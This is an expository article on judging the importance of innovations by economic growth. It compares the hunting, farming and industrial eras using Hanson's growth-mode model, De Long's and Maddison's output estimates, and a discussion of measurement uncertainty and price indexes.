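# Economic growth as a measure of an innovation's importance: human intelligence, agriculture and industrialisation compared

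## What it means to rank innovations by economic growth

One way economists and historians judge an innovation's importance is by how much it enlarged the world economy or made it grow faster. They measure the size of the economy by gross world product, or world output, which is the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. Discussion centres on human intelligence, agriculture and industrialisation, and some researchers now compare artificial intelligence with them.

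Some writers claim that one innovation outranks all others. An essayist quoted in the newsletter Roots of Progress sums up recorded history as "Everything was awful for a very long time, and then the industrial revolution happened." In a passage quoted in O'Reilly's *The Great Enrichment*, the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey argues that nothing as important as modern economic growth has happened since people first domesticated plants and animals, and perhaps not since language began. McCloskey's evidence is that income per head has risen since the eighteenth century by a factor of 8.5 worldwide, and by 15 or 20 in places like Britain.

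Growth is an appealing yardstick because a ranking by world output starts from a number that other people can check. Husick (2008), in *From Stone to Silicon*, instead ranked 25 innovations by the size of their effect on human life multiplied by the number of lives affected. The size of that effect can't be looked up, so Husick relied on the considered opinion of many people. Farming came seventh, one place behind clothing, and the steam engine came twenty-second. Husick describes the order as neither right nor wrong and invites readers to dispute it.

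### The three candidates

- Human intelligence is the capacity to learn, plan and copy skills from others, which let early humans live by hunting and gathering in many different environments. *Homo sapiens* emerged in Africa nearly 300,000 years ago, as the economist Oded Galor notes in *Unified Growth Theory* (2024), though some accounts of the hunting economy start with earlier ancestors about two million years ago.
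- Agriculture is the domestication of plants and animals, which began about ten thousand years ago and replaced foraging as the main source of food.
- Industrialisation is the wave of technological and organisational change that began in Britain in the eighteenth century and, in the definition of CORE Econ's *The continuous technological revolution*, turned an agricultural and craft-based economy into a commercial and industrial one.

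Human intelligence, agriculture and industrialisation are not inventions in the everyday sense. In *The Impacts of Technological Invention on Economic Growth*, Reamer (2014) distinguishes invention, which is devising something new and useful, from innovation, which is bringing new ideas into use. Only innovation can affect output, since an idea that nobody uses produces nothing. The gap between invention and use can be long. Husick dates the first steam engine to 1690 and estimates that it took over a hundred years to reach the form that drove locomotives and steamboats.

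Reamer also sorts inventions into five types: symbols such as the alphabet, the domestication of plants and animals, technologies, institutions, and explanations of how the world works. Agriculture has its own type, and industrialisation mixes several. Human intelligence fits none of them because natural selection, not people, produced it. It still belongs in the comparison because, as the economist Robin Hanson observes in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), growth in a human-like economy seems to have been impossible before there was a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain.

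### Output, growth rates and doubling times

For recent centuries, world output is the combined gross domestic product (GDP) of all countries. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2026) gives it in international dollars at 2021 prices. The international dollar is a hypothetical currency that buys the same quantity and quality of goods in any country and any year. The series starts in the year 1, and figures for earlier times are based on population estimates.

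Hanson prefers output to population as a summary of recent history because output reflects how people, technology and capital together enable people to get things they value. But GDP, as Reamer points out, measures production at market values more than it measures well-being. It largely misses free smartphone apps and the effects of climate change, and it does not show who receives the gains.

Output equals population times output per person, so when annual growth rates are small, the growth rate of output is roughly the growth rate of population plus that of output per person. If population grows by 1% a year and output per person by 2%, output grows by about 3%.

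Growth rates in the distant past were so small that percentages are hard to read, so writers on long-run growth often use the doubling time, the number of years in which output doubles at a given growth rate. If output grows at a steady rate $g$, written as a decimal, the doubling time $T$ satisfies $(1+g)^T = 2$, which gives

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)} \approx \frac{0.693}{g}.$$

The approximation works well when $g$ is small. Hanson estimates doubling times of 224,000 years for the hunting economy, 909 years for the farming economy, and roughly 15 years for the economy around the year 2000. The table converts these doubling times into growth rates.

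| Doubling time | Growth per year | Time needed to grow by 3.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 224,000 years | about 0.0003% | about 10,000 years |
| 909 years | about 0.08% | about 40 years |
| 15 years | about 4.7% | about 8 months |

The last column uses 3.1%, the International Monetary Fund's forecast for world economic growth in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The economy now grows by as much, proportionally, in one slow year as the farming economy did in forty years, which was about as long as most people could then expect to live. At 3.1% a year, the economy doubles in about 23 years, so the 15-year figure still in circulation is too short for the present.

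### Why early growth produced people and not wealth

An economy can double its output by doubling the number of people or by doubling what each of them produces. Before the nineteenth century, growth nearly always came from having more people. Economists explain this with a mechanism that Thomas Malthus set out in 1798. In a Malthusian economy, better technology leads to a larger population but not to lasting increases in income per person. This happens if output per worker falls as more workers share a fixed amount of land, and if population grows whenever income rises above subsistence, the level below which population declines.

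CORE Econ's *Explaining the flat part of the hockey stick* gives a numerical example. A country has 1,500 farmers, each producing 500 kilograms of grain, which is the subsistence level. Total output is 750,000 kilograms and the population is steady. A better crop or plough then raises output to 600 kilograms per farmer, or 900,000 in total. Because people who are better off marry earlier, have more children and die later, the number of farmers rises. Each then has less land to work, so output per farmer falls. The population stops growing when there are 2,100 farmers, each again producing 500 kilograms. Total output is then 1,050,000 kilograms, 40% more than at the start.

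The new crop is a large success if innovations are ranked by total output, but in the long run it counts for nothing if they are ranked by output per person, as McCloskey ranks them. Galor finds that a fifteenth-century English farmer lived in conditions close to those of a shepherd in Jericho at the dawn of agriculture, despite thousands of years of invention in between.

The mechanism worked in reverse in England when the population fell. According to figures that CORE Econ reproduces, England had about 4.9 million people in the 1280s, and real wages were 61% of their 1860 level. Plague then cut the population to 2.3 million by the 1490s, and wages rose to 96%. By the 1610s the population was back to 4.7 million and wages had fallen to 57%.

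However, the adjustment was very slow. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, fitted a Malthusian model to English wages and population between 1250 and 1870. They found that a doubling of real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. At that speed, the 1,500 farmers in the example would need roughly 150 to 300 years to get halfway to 2,100, and several generations would enjoy the better harvests. The claim that technology brought no lasting gain in income therefore holds over many centuries, but it can be badly wrong for any single century.

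### Three standards of importance

To say that an innovation "did the most for growth" can mean several different things. Three standards cover most of the arguments.

- The output multiple is the factor by which world output grew during the period that an innovation dominated. Hanson reports it as a number of doublings, so that ten doublings correspond to a multiple of 1,024.
- The speed-up factor is the old doubling time divided by the new one after the innovation spread. Hanson's doubling times give about 246 for farming (224,000 divided by 909) and about 61 for industry (909 divided by 15), which matches the range of 60 to 250 in a later article of his that Econlib (2008) excerpts.
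- The counterfactual contribution is actual output minus the output there would have been without the innovation. It is an amount and not a ratio.

An invented example shows how far the three can differ. An island produces one unit of output a year, and its output doubles every 2,000 years. The islanders invent fishing nets, and output doubles every 1,000 years for the next 10,000 years. Then they build terraced fields, and for 200 years output doubles every 50 years. Finally they build engines, and for 150 years output doubles every 25 years. Each innovation's counterfactual contribution is calculated by assuming that, without it, output would have kept growing at the previous rate until the end of the period.

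| Innovation | Output at end of period | Output multiple | Speed-up factor | Counterfactual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2 | 992 |
| Terraces | 16,384 | 16 | 20 | about 15,200 |
| Engines | 1,048,576 | 64 | 2 | about 917,500 |

Nets have the highest output multiple, terraces the highest speed-up factor and engines the largest counterfactual contribution. The arithmetic is correct, and the islanders could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which innovation mattered most.

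The example also shows a weakness in each standard. The multiple for nets comes from the 10,000 years that passed before anyone thought of terraces, so a slow innovation can score well simply because nothing replaced it. The multiple for engines will keep rising for as long as the age of engines lasts, and the same is true of industry in the real world. The speed-up factor doesn't measure how long the faster growth lasted. The counterfactual contribution depends on a guess about events that never happened. If the islanders would have built engines anyway, only 25 years later, the contribution of the actual engines drops from about 917,500 units to about 307,000.

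### Two built-in biases

Ranking innovations by absolute gains favours the latest one, because it acts on the largest economy. In the island's final year, a 0.1% improvement adds more output than the whole island produced after ten thousand years of nets. World output is also concentrated in the recent past. Conversable Economist (2011) reports a calculation by *The Economist* that 55% of all output of the previous 2,010 years came in the twentieth century and another 23% in the first ten years of the twenty-first. An innovation whose use had died out by 1900 could have affected at most 22% of the total.

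Counting people instead of output reduces the bias but does not remove it. By the same calculation, about 34% of the years that people lived in that period fell after 1900. Husick, who multiplies by the number of lives, acknowledges that the formula favours newer innovations and says this is because most people who ever lived did so in the last 200 years. That is an exaggeration, but the formula does favour newer innovations. The output multiple and the speed-up factor avoid the problem because both are ratios and do not depend on the economy's starting size.

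A ranking that credits an innovation with all the later growth that depended on it favours the earliest innovations. Roots of Progress traces the Industrial Revolution back to English farming, which had begun to improve at least a century earlier and freed workers for industry, then to the growth of London from the mid-1500s, which drew those workers off the land, and then to the foreign trade that drove London's growth. Tracing causes this way has no natural stopping point. Husick's list also reaches back to underlying innovations, even though the formula favours recent ones. Husick ranks spoken language first because all cooperation depends on it, then adds deliberate teaching as "Innovation #0" because everything else on the list depends on it.

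Suppose that nobody on the island could have built terraces without nets, or engines without terraces. Without nets, output in the final year would have been about 36 units instead of 1,048,576, so more than 99.99% of that output can be credited to nets. By the same reasoning, 99.9% can be credited to terraces and 87.5% to engines. These shares add up to 287% of actual output, and nets rank first only because they are the oldest innovation.

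Hanson avoids tracing credit back indefinitely by crediting only innovations that changed the growth rate itself. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, on Overcoming Bias, he leaves out language, writing and electronic computing because none of them seems to have altered the growth rate at the time. He regards them as plausibly important enabling factors that were not sufficient on their own. But he also allows that the final step before each jump in growth may have depended on several earlier ones. Because his rule credits only that final step, it excludes language, which Husick ranks first on the list of 25.

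## How world output is estimated for times without records

Hanson's doubling times for hunting and farming describe periods in which nobody recorded output. The Romans took censuses, but no one tried to estimate a nation's income systematically until at least the seventeenth century, as Asterisk's *GDP* points out. Researchers fill the gap with a short calculation:

1. Estimate how many people were alive at a given date.
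2. Assume or model the average income per person, almost always close to subsistence.
3. Multiply the two.
4. Join the result to modern national accounts, using the same prices throughout.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, estimates world output in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion a year by multiplying a population of 4 million by an income of $400 per person. The $400 is the economist Angus Maddison's figure for subsistence living, in international dollars at 1990 prices, the unit that most of the long series use. The economist Bradford De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present*, uses the same population but an income of $344 per person, which gives $1.38 billion. Much of the later work on long-run growth, including Hanson's, uses De Long's series.

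### Where the population figures come from

*How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (Newberry, 2023) describes three ways to estimate how many people were alive in the distant past. Geneticists can date mutations in living people and infer when populations grew. Archaeologists can count bones, tools and pots, on the reasoning that more people leave more behind. Neither method yet gives reliable world totals over many millennia, so nearly all published totals come from the third method, educated guesswork.

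Most of the guesses go back to one book, the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978). The economist Michael Kremer used it for most of his 1993 population series and took three earlier figures from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey. De Long then used Kremer's series. Maddison relied heavily on the *Atlas* for the years before 1500, and Newberry finds that HYDE, a widely used historical database, is nearly identical to it before the mid-twentieth century. De Long observes that the published series are mostly close to one another, but adds that this doesn't necessarily make them correct.

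Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examined how McEvedy and Jones arrived at their population figures. For recent times they reproduced census counts. For earlier times they worked backwards from the first census, gave neighbouring countries the same growth rate, or judged how many people a given kind of economy could support. They reported Burma's population back to 400 BC, although their oldest Burmese source was a 1783 count of houses. They gave Afghanistan half the population of Iran at every date before 1900. In their figures, the population exactly doubled between the years 1 and 1000 in 35% of the countries they covered.

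McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that they had pulled figures out of the sky, though "not often."

Better records can overturn the guesses even for a well-documented country. The *Atlas* implies that the population of England and Wales grew by 0.26% a year between 1650 and 1700. The historians Wrigley and Schofield, who reconstructed births, deaths and migration, found that it shrank by 0.07% a year.

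The evidence is thinnest before 10,000 BC. Deevey's three figures are 125,000 people in one million BC, 1 million in 300,000 BC and 3.34 million in 25,000 BC. Hanson regarded them as speculation and replaced them with two newer estimates, of about 10,000 people in two million BC and about half a million in 750,000 BC. The first estimate comes from genetic evidence, but the geneticists concluded only that they could not reject steady exponential growth from two million BC to 10,000 BC, which is much weaker than finding that it occurred.

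Hanson's doubling time for the hunting economy follows almost directly from these numbers. Growth from 10,000 people to 4 million is 8.6 doublings. Over 1.99 million years, that is one doubling every 230,000 years, close to the 224,000 in Hanson's model. A growth rate for nearly all of human prehistory therefore depends on three population estimates.

### Income per person

For the years before 1500, Maddison assumed that average income stayed constant near subsistence. De Long instead inferred income from population growth. Between 1820 and the Second World War, world population grew faster when world income was higher, and each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. De Long assumed that the same relationship held in earlier times and used it to estimate incomes from the population series.

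In De Long's series, average income rises from $344 in 10,000 BC to $530 in 800 BC, falls to $331 in 1300 and recovers to $512 in 1500. All of these movements come from the population series, because the calculation uses no wage, harvest or tax records from before 1820. The dip in 1300, for example, follows a century in which population stays at 360 million in Kremer's series. An error in the population figures therefore affects De Long's output series twice, through the number of people and through the income assigned to each of them.

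De Long gives another argument for low incomes in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), a reprint of the 1998 paper with new passages. Well-fed populations without modern medicine can double every generation, as European settlers in the Americas did. World population grew by only about 0.07% a year between 5000 BC and 1345, so food and other resources must have been scarce. De Long jokingly describes this procedure as making data up "out of thin air".

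The argument reasonably supports the view that incomes were low on average. It doesn't establish a dollar figure or rule out long periods of higher living standards, especially given how slowly Bouscasse and colleagues found that population responded to income in England.

### Joining the estimates to modern statistics

Maddison also compiled national estimates of output, which the Maddison Project has continued. The latest release, *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2023), covers 169 countries up to 2022. According to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, it has close to 2,800 data points for the preindustrial period, while Maddison's original had 158 for the years before 1820. A few of the database's preindustrial estimates come directly from tax records, such as those for England in 1086, Tuscany in 1427 and Holland in 1514. Most are inferred from real wages and the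 share of people living in towns.

These improvements mostly concern single countries, and few have been incorporated into estimates of world output. Our World in Data's series for world output uses World Bank figures from 1990 onwards. It extends them back to 1820 with growth rates from the Maddison Project, and then back to the year 1 with growth rates from Maddison's own final database of 2010. A chart of this series with "2026" in its source line therefore still shows Maddison's older estimate for the year 1000, in newer prices.

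Even the nineteenth-century figures are less reliable than a smooth curve makes them look. Bolt and van Zanden grade the estimates from 1 (official statistics) to 4 (a range of proxy information). For 1820, Western Europe, East Asia and the group of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand get a 3, and every other region gets a 4. No region gets a 1 until 1950.

| Period | Population | Income per person |
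|---|---|---|
| Before 10,000 BC | Guesses, with some inference from genes | Assumption |
| 10,000 BC to 1500 | Mostly guesses, with a few early censuses | Assumption, or inference from population growth; tax records in a few places |
| 1500 to 1820 | Inference from local records; guesses for many countries | Inference from wages and towns; assumption elsewhere |
| 1820 to 1950 | Censuses in a growing number of countries | Historians' reconstructions, weakest for sub-Saharan Africa |
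| Since 1950 | Mostly censuses | Official national accounts |

### World output in AD 1

The estimates for AD 1 show how much these choices matter. McEvedy and Jones put world population at 170 million, while a 1999 United Nations report put it at 300 million. Published estimates in a U.S. Census Bureau table range from 170 to 400 million. De Long estimates income per person at $404, or $109 after adjusting for goods that did not yet exist.

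| Population | At $109 per person | At $404 per person |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | $18.5 billion | $68.7 billion |
| 300 million | $32.7 billion | $121.2 billion |

The highest result is 6.5 times the lowest. Replacing De Long's $404 with Maddison's $400 would barely change the right-hand column, but their agreement doesn't confirm either figure, because both methods tie income to subsistence.

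Such errors have a modest effect on comparisons over very long periods. De Long's series without the new-goods adjustment grows about 470-fold between 10,000 BC and 1800, or nearly nine doublings. If the starting figure is wrong by a factor of 1.5, the total changes by about 0.6 doublings.

Growth rates over shorter periods are much more sensitive to errors, because one wrong output figure distorts the rates before and after it in opposite directions. The next table keeps De Long's unadjusted output figures for 1000 BC ($23.6 billion) and AD 1000 ($131 billion) and changes only the figure for AD 1.

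| Output in AD 1 | Doubling time, 1000 BC to AD 1 | Doubling time, AD 1 to 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| $45.8 billion (1.5 times lower) | about 1,040 years | about 660 years |
| $68.7 billion (De Long) | about 650 years | about 1,070 years |
| $103.0 billion (1.5 times higher) | about 470 years | about 2,880 years |

Growth after AD 1 slows with De Long's figure, speeds up with the lower figure and almost stops with the higher one. These rows could support three quite different accounts of the ancient economy, and an error of 1.5 times is plausible. Newberry notes that HYDE's compilers put the uncertainty of their own population figures at 75% for AD 1 and 95% for 10,000 BC.

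In general, if one figure is wrong by a factor $k$ and the neighbouring figure is $T$ years away, the growth rate between them is off by

$$\frac{\ln k}{T}.$$

For $k = 1.5$ and a gap of 1,000 years, that is 0.04 percentage points a year. For a gap of 100 years, it is 0.4 points, nearly six times the average population growth rate between 5000 BC and 1345. Adding more dates to a series of guesses therefore makes the curve look more detailed but its growth rates less reliable.

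### What the estimates cannot test

Many charts of world income per person show a flat line until about 1800 and then a steep rise. If the person who drew the chart assumed constant income before 1500, the flat line before that date isn't evidence that income was constant. Newberry rejects the series based on Maddison's assumption for this reason and prefers De Long's. Newberry concludes from De Long's series that income per person had a single great turning point, around the Industrial Revolution.

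De Long's series still has this problem. It shows high incomes only when population is growing fast, so it would miss a society that became richer without having more children. The method assumes the Malthusian account of history, so it cannot be used to test that account.

The population figures have their own circularity. Guinnane points out that McEvedy and Jones often inferred population from their impression of a country's economy, and economists have since used those populations as a stand-in for the size of the economy. McEvedy and Jones also defended their figure for AD 1 by saying that it fitted an exponential curve, which they wrote everyone agreed was the best description of population growth. This matters for deciding whether early growth was steady or accelerating, a question Ben Garfinkel examines in his review of early growth data.

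Some evidence does not depend on these assumptions. De Long cites studies of skeletons in which men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches tall, against 69 inches both before agriculture and today. Height reflects food and disease in childhood, so the bones are good evidence that most farmers were poor, though they reveal little about clothing, housing or tools. They also suggest that income, at least as measured by nutrition, fell after people adopted farming, a change that estimates assuming constant income would miss.

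Studies of individual countries also find changes in income that the assumption of flat incomes rules out. Bolt and van Zanden report that two independent teams reconstructed Chinese output before 1900, and both found that output per person fell by about a third during the eighteenth century. There is good evidence that incomes were low before 1800, but the idea that they were flat is mostly an assumption, and it doesn't always hold where historians have enough records to check it.

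### Why prices fail over long periods

Statisticians combine bread, cloth and candles into one total by multiplying each quantity by a price and adding up the values. To compare two years, they must use the same prices for both, and over long periods the choice of prices can determine the result.

Suppose an economy makes 100 loaves and 10 units of light in one year, when a unit of light costs as much as five loaves. Two centuries later it makes 200 loaves and 10,000 units of light, and a unit of light costs a hundredth of a loaf. At the old prices, output has grown from 150 loaves' worth to 50,200, or about 335-fold. At the new prices, it has grown from 100.1 to 300, or about threefold. Both calculations are correct, but neither set of prices suits both years, because light became much cheaper as it became plentiful.

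Light is a good test case because physicists can measure it. In a 1997 study, *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, the economist William Nordhaus calculated how long people had to work to buy 1,000 lumen-hours, which is less than an old 100-watt bulb gives off in an hour. It took more than 40 hours in Babylonia with a sesame-oil lamp, a little over 5 hours in 1800 with tallow candles, and less than half a second in 1992 with a compact fluorescent bulb. The work required fell by a factor of about 8 over the 3,500 years before 1800, and by a factor of about 45,000 in the two centuries after.

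Official price indexes missed most of this because they tracked the prices of candles, oil, gas and electricity rather than the price of the light they produced. Nordhaus found that conventional methods had overstated the rise in the price of light since 1800 by a factor of between 900 and 1,600. Few other goods have improved so much, so this factor does not apply to the whole economy. But when statisticians overstate the rise in prices, they understate the growth of output by the same proportion.

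De Long estimated that about three-quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on goods that did not exist in 1800, and reasoned that the range of goods had therefore grown fourfold. In some growth models, real output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of different goods, so De Long multiplied the growth of income since 1800 by four. This raises the estimated growth in world income per person between 1800 and 2000 from 8.5-fold to about 34-fold. De Long admits that the multiplier is somewhat arbitrary and also publishes the series without it.

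AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses the series that is not adjusted for new goods, while Hanson uses the adjusted one. Between 1950 and 2000, world output doubled every 15 years in the adjusted series and about every 17.7 years in the unadjusted one. The adjustment therefore shortens Hanson's doubling time for the modern economy, and without it the speed-up factor for industry would be about 51 instead of 61.

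De Long defends the adjustment by imagining a person with a modern income who could buy only things that already existed in 1800, and who he thinks would be extremely unhappy. Newberry replies that the fair comparison is with someone who grew up around 1800 and remembers nothing else. They disagree partly about whether output should measure what people can do or how satisfied they are with it, and better data would not settle that question.

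The adjustment begins in 1800, which is a larger problem for ranking innovations. De Long's method adds two doublings to industry's growth for the wider range of goods but none to agriculture's, even though bread, beer, pottery and metal tools were also new goods that most foragers lacked. Extending the method to the farming period would require estimating how many kinds of goods foragers had and what farmers lost, such as a varied wild diet.

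### Whether foragers and city dwellers can share a unit

Price differences between countries are a further difficulty. Maddison's method takes relative price levels in 1990 and projects them backwards. The economic historian Emanuele Felice, quoted in De Long (2016), *Must-read*, objects that this assumes differences in the cost of living stayed the same for centuries or even millennia. Bolt and van Zanden tested an alternative that uses all the international price comparisons made since 1950, but it put a rather high share of countries below subsistence in the early years. Because those populations survived, the alternative method must be in error. Bolt and van Zanden kept the 1990 prices for historical work as the best compromise.

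A more basic objection is that prices come from markets. Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* argues that people in the ancient world exchanged only a tiny fraction of goods and services for money. Among foragers the fraction was practically zero. An estimate that a forager produced $400 a year means that an economist has valued food, shelter and hides at prices the forager never faced.

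Hanson uses a different unit, the number of people who could live at subsistence. It suits the Malthusian economies of the hunting and farming periods but makes less sense after 1800. On De Long's unadjusted figures, world output in 2000 was $38.3 trillion, enough to keep about 96 billion people alive at $400 each. The farmland of 2000 could not have fed that many. Much of the output was software, surgery and air travel, and trying to exchange it all for grain would have driven the price of grain up very fast.

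The two economies can sensibly be compared on the products they share, chiefly food and shelter. Counting people also works for comparing hunting with farming. But when most output consists of things that one of the economies could not make, the ratio between their outputs depends on the convention used to count new goods, and reasonable conventions give ratios that differ by a factor of four or more. In this respect, the comparison of agriculture with industry is less secure than the comparison of agriculture with foraging, even though the records for industry are far better.

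## World output as a series of separate growth periods

The history of world output can be seen as a few long periods, each with a roughly constant growth rate. In this view, only the rare innovations that began a new period changed the pace of growth. Hanson turned the idea into a mathematical model and called the periods growth modes. He wrote the paper in September 1998 and revised it several times. The doubling times of 224,000 and 909 years, and the model's other results given below, come from the revision of 3 May 2000.

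Hanson fitted the model to 54 estimates of world output, nearly all of them De Long's.

### Adding exponentials together

Hanson's simpler version treats world output as a sum of terms that each double at fixed intervals:

$$Y(t) = A_1 2^{t/T_1} + A_2 2^{t/T_2} + \dots$$

Here $A_i$ is the size of term $i$ at the starting date and $T_i$ is its doubling time. All the terms exist from the beginning, but a fast-growing term makes no visible difference while it is tiny.

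Suppose one part of an economy starts at 1,000 and doubles every 100 years, while another starts at 1 and doubles every 10 years. After 50 years the slow part has reached about 1,414 and the fast part only 32. The two are equal after about 111 years. After 200 years the slow part has reached 4,000 and the fast part more than a million. A chart of the total on a logarithmic scale shows a gentle straight line, a bend and then a steep straight line, although neither part changed its growth rate.

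Hanson's fit with four terms had an average error of 1.8%, and his fit with three terms was visibly worse. A simple hyperbola, in which growth accelerates continuously, had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004.

It isn't clear what these percentages measure. They can hardly be errors in output, because any curve that doubles every 909 years must miss De Long's figure for either 1000 BC or AD 1 by around 15%. They are useful for comparing the models, but not for judging how accurately any of them describes the past.

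### Sharp and gradual transitions

A plain sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt, which is why the sum model needs a fourth term. Hanson's preferred version has only three terms. It combines them with a formula that economists use for inputs that can partly replace one another, called constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

$$C = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

Here $x$ is the old mode, $y$ is the new one and $a$ sets how they interact. If $a = 1$, the formula is a sum. If $a$ is very large, output equals the larger term, and the economy switches abruptly when the new mode overtakes the old. The modes mostly replace each other if $a$ is above 1, while each makes the other more productive if $a$ is between 0 and 1.

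The effect of $a$ on the speed of a transition is easiest to see in growth rates. If $g_x$ and $g_y$ are the growth rates of the two modes, combined output grows at

$$g = (1-w)\,g_x + w\,g_y, \qquad \text{where } \frac{w}{1-w} = \left(\frac{y}{x}\right)^a.$$

The weight $w$ on the new mode rises from near 0 to near 1 as $y$ outgrows $x$. When $a$ is small, a large change in $y/x$ moves the weight only slightly, so growth accelerates slowly. Halving $a$ doubles the length of the transition.

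Hanson estimated $a$ at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. With these values, the weight on farming takes about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90%, which is about 1% of the time output took to double under hunting. The weight on industry takes about 430 years, nearly half the doubling time under farming. In a plain sum, where $a$ is 1, the weight on industry would take about 40 years to rise by the same amount.

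Hanson's explanation is that farming and hunting competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology in turn improved farming.

The CES version had an average error of 1.7%, and its total squared error was 8.5% smaller than the sum model's.

| Mode (CES model) | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of output | Output multiple | Speed-up factor |
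|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 | about 480 | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | about 190 | about 246 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 | about 590 and rising | about 144 |

### The ranking and how easily it changes

Industry has the largest output multiple, followed by hunting and then farming. Farming has the largest speed-up factor. Industry has by far the largest counterfactual contribution, because Hanson counts its doublings by comparing actual output with what the older modes alone would have produced. By this method, the older modes would have produced about 1/590 of actual output in 2000.

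His way of counting matters a great deal for industry. If he had counted only the growth after a mode became dominant, a mode that became dominant in 2020 would have had no multiple when he wrote the paper.

The speed-up factor for industry is also higher than the 61 implied by actual growth around 2000, because it is based on a doubling time of 6.3 years. Growth would eventually approach that rate if the transition ran to completion, but it has never reached it. At the recent pace of one doubling in about 23 years, the factor is only about 40. Farming has the larger speed-up factor whichever of these figures is used for industry.

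The multiples differ less than they seem to, because output doubled only 1.6 more times under industry than under farming, and the starting figures in the series are guesses. In the abstract for another version of his paper, Hanson describes every mode as having multiplied output by "a few hundred". He treats this similarity as a regularity that might help to predict the next mode.

The sum model gives quite different figures for industry.

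| Mode (sum model) | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of output | Output multiple | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.7 | about 420 | |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 7.5 | about 180 | about 267 |
| Unexplained | 58 years | 1730 | 3.2 | about 9 | about 15 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | more than 6.3 | about 79 and rising | about 4 |

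Hanson found no natural interpretation for the mode in which output doubles every 58 years. He thought it only smoothed the transition from farming to industry. If it is a separate mode, industry falls behind hunting and farming on both measures. If it is the early part of industry, industry has about 9.5 doublings in total, which multiply output by roughly 720, and it ranks first again. The speed-up factor from farming to industry is then about 57. The two models fit the data almost equally well, so the data don't show whether industrialisation was one event or two.

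Industry's first place also depends on DeLong's fourfold allowance for new goods. Without it, industry's multiple in the CES model drops from about 590 to about 147, and industry ranks last.

Farming's lead in the speed-up factor depends on when the hunting mode began. *Phase transitions and AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the hunting mode might have begun only around 200,000 BC rather than two million BC. If the same 8.9 doublings took a tenth of the time, hunting output doubled about every 22,000 years. Farming's speed-up factor would then be about 24, well below industry's. A single contestable choice can therefore change either first place in the ranking.

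The CES formula also makes it hard to credit growth to one mode, because it describes how growth accelerated without dividing the result between farming and industry. With $a = 0.094$, two modes of equal size produce about 1,600 times as much together as either would alone. Hanson's parameters make the industrial term in 2000 only about a ninth as large as the farming term, so nearly all of industry's multiple of 590 comes from the interaction between them. Removing the older modes and keeping only industry would reduce output by a factor of about 5,000, even more than removing industry would.

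### Inventions that left no mark on growth

Because Hanson credits only innovations that changed the growth rate, he argues in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, that the innovations behind the transitions, whatever they were, were "far more potent" than fire, writing, computers or plastics. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004), he likewise leaves cities, printing presses, steam engines and electricity out of a short summary of history.

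To assess recent inventions, Hanson uses Maddison's series for 1950 to 2003. World growth was fairly steady throughout, and he finds no acceleration that could be credited to a particular technology. He explains the steadiness by the size of the economy. A product may depend on dozens of technologies, so even a great improvement in one usually improves the product only a little. Across thousands of products, many small improvements average out to smooth growth.

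Steady growth doesn't show that the inventions made during it were unimportant. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the growth economist Jones (2026) reports that growth in the United States has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, a period that includes electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. In a set of lecture slides, Jones suggests that these inventions may be what kept growth from slowing down.

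Suppose, for example, that each major invention raises output by 64% over 25 years and then has no further effect, and that a new one arrives every 25 years. Output then grows steadily by about 2% a year, and no single invention visibly changes the growth rate. If one invention never arrives and nothing replaces it, output stagnates for 25 years and is 39% lower from then on than it would have been. If none arrive, growth stops.

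Hanson accepts much of this. In *The Growth Groove Game*, he describes growth within a mode as a balance between a tendency to slow as people use up the most promising ideas and a tendency to speed up because a more powerful economy can explore more ideas. He writes that most changes help sustain a mode without altering its basic pattern.

Hanson and Jones therefore agree that growth was steady and that inventions helped to sustain it. They differ on whether sustaining growth makes an invention important. An invention that holds growth at 2% has a speed-up factor of 1, which counts as no importance by that measure, even though its counterfactual contribution can be large. Hanson's claim is sound if it means that computers had not started a new growth mode by 2003, but it doesn't follow that computers did little for growth.

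For older inventions, the lack of a visible acceleration in growth is hardly evidence that none occurred. The data include only two output estimates before 10,000 BC, so they could not show an acceleration caused by fire or language even if one had happened. The effect of writing is almost as hard to test because the ancient figures probably contain errors.

Slow adoption also hides the effect of an invention. In a separate essay, Hanson concludes that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as broadly useful as the computer. An invention that spreads over fifty years, reaching different countries at different times, raises world growth a little for a long time and produces no sudden jump.

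Hanson also argues from timing, which does not require precise output data. The earliest known writing is much later than the first farms, so writing can't have caused farming unless it is far older than the known examples. Anyone who credits writing with industrialisation has to explain why it had so little effect on growth for thousands of years before 1800. This is a good objection to writing as the sole cause of industrialisation, but writing could still have been one of several necessary conditions.

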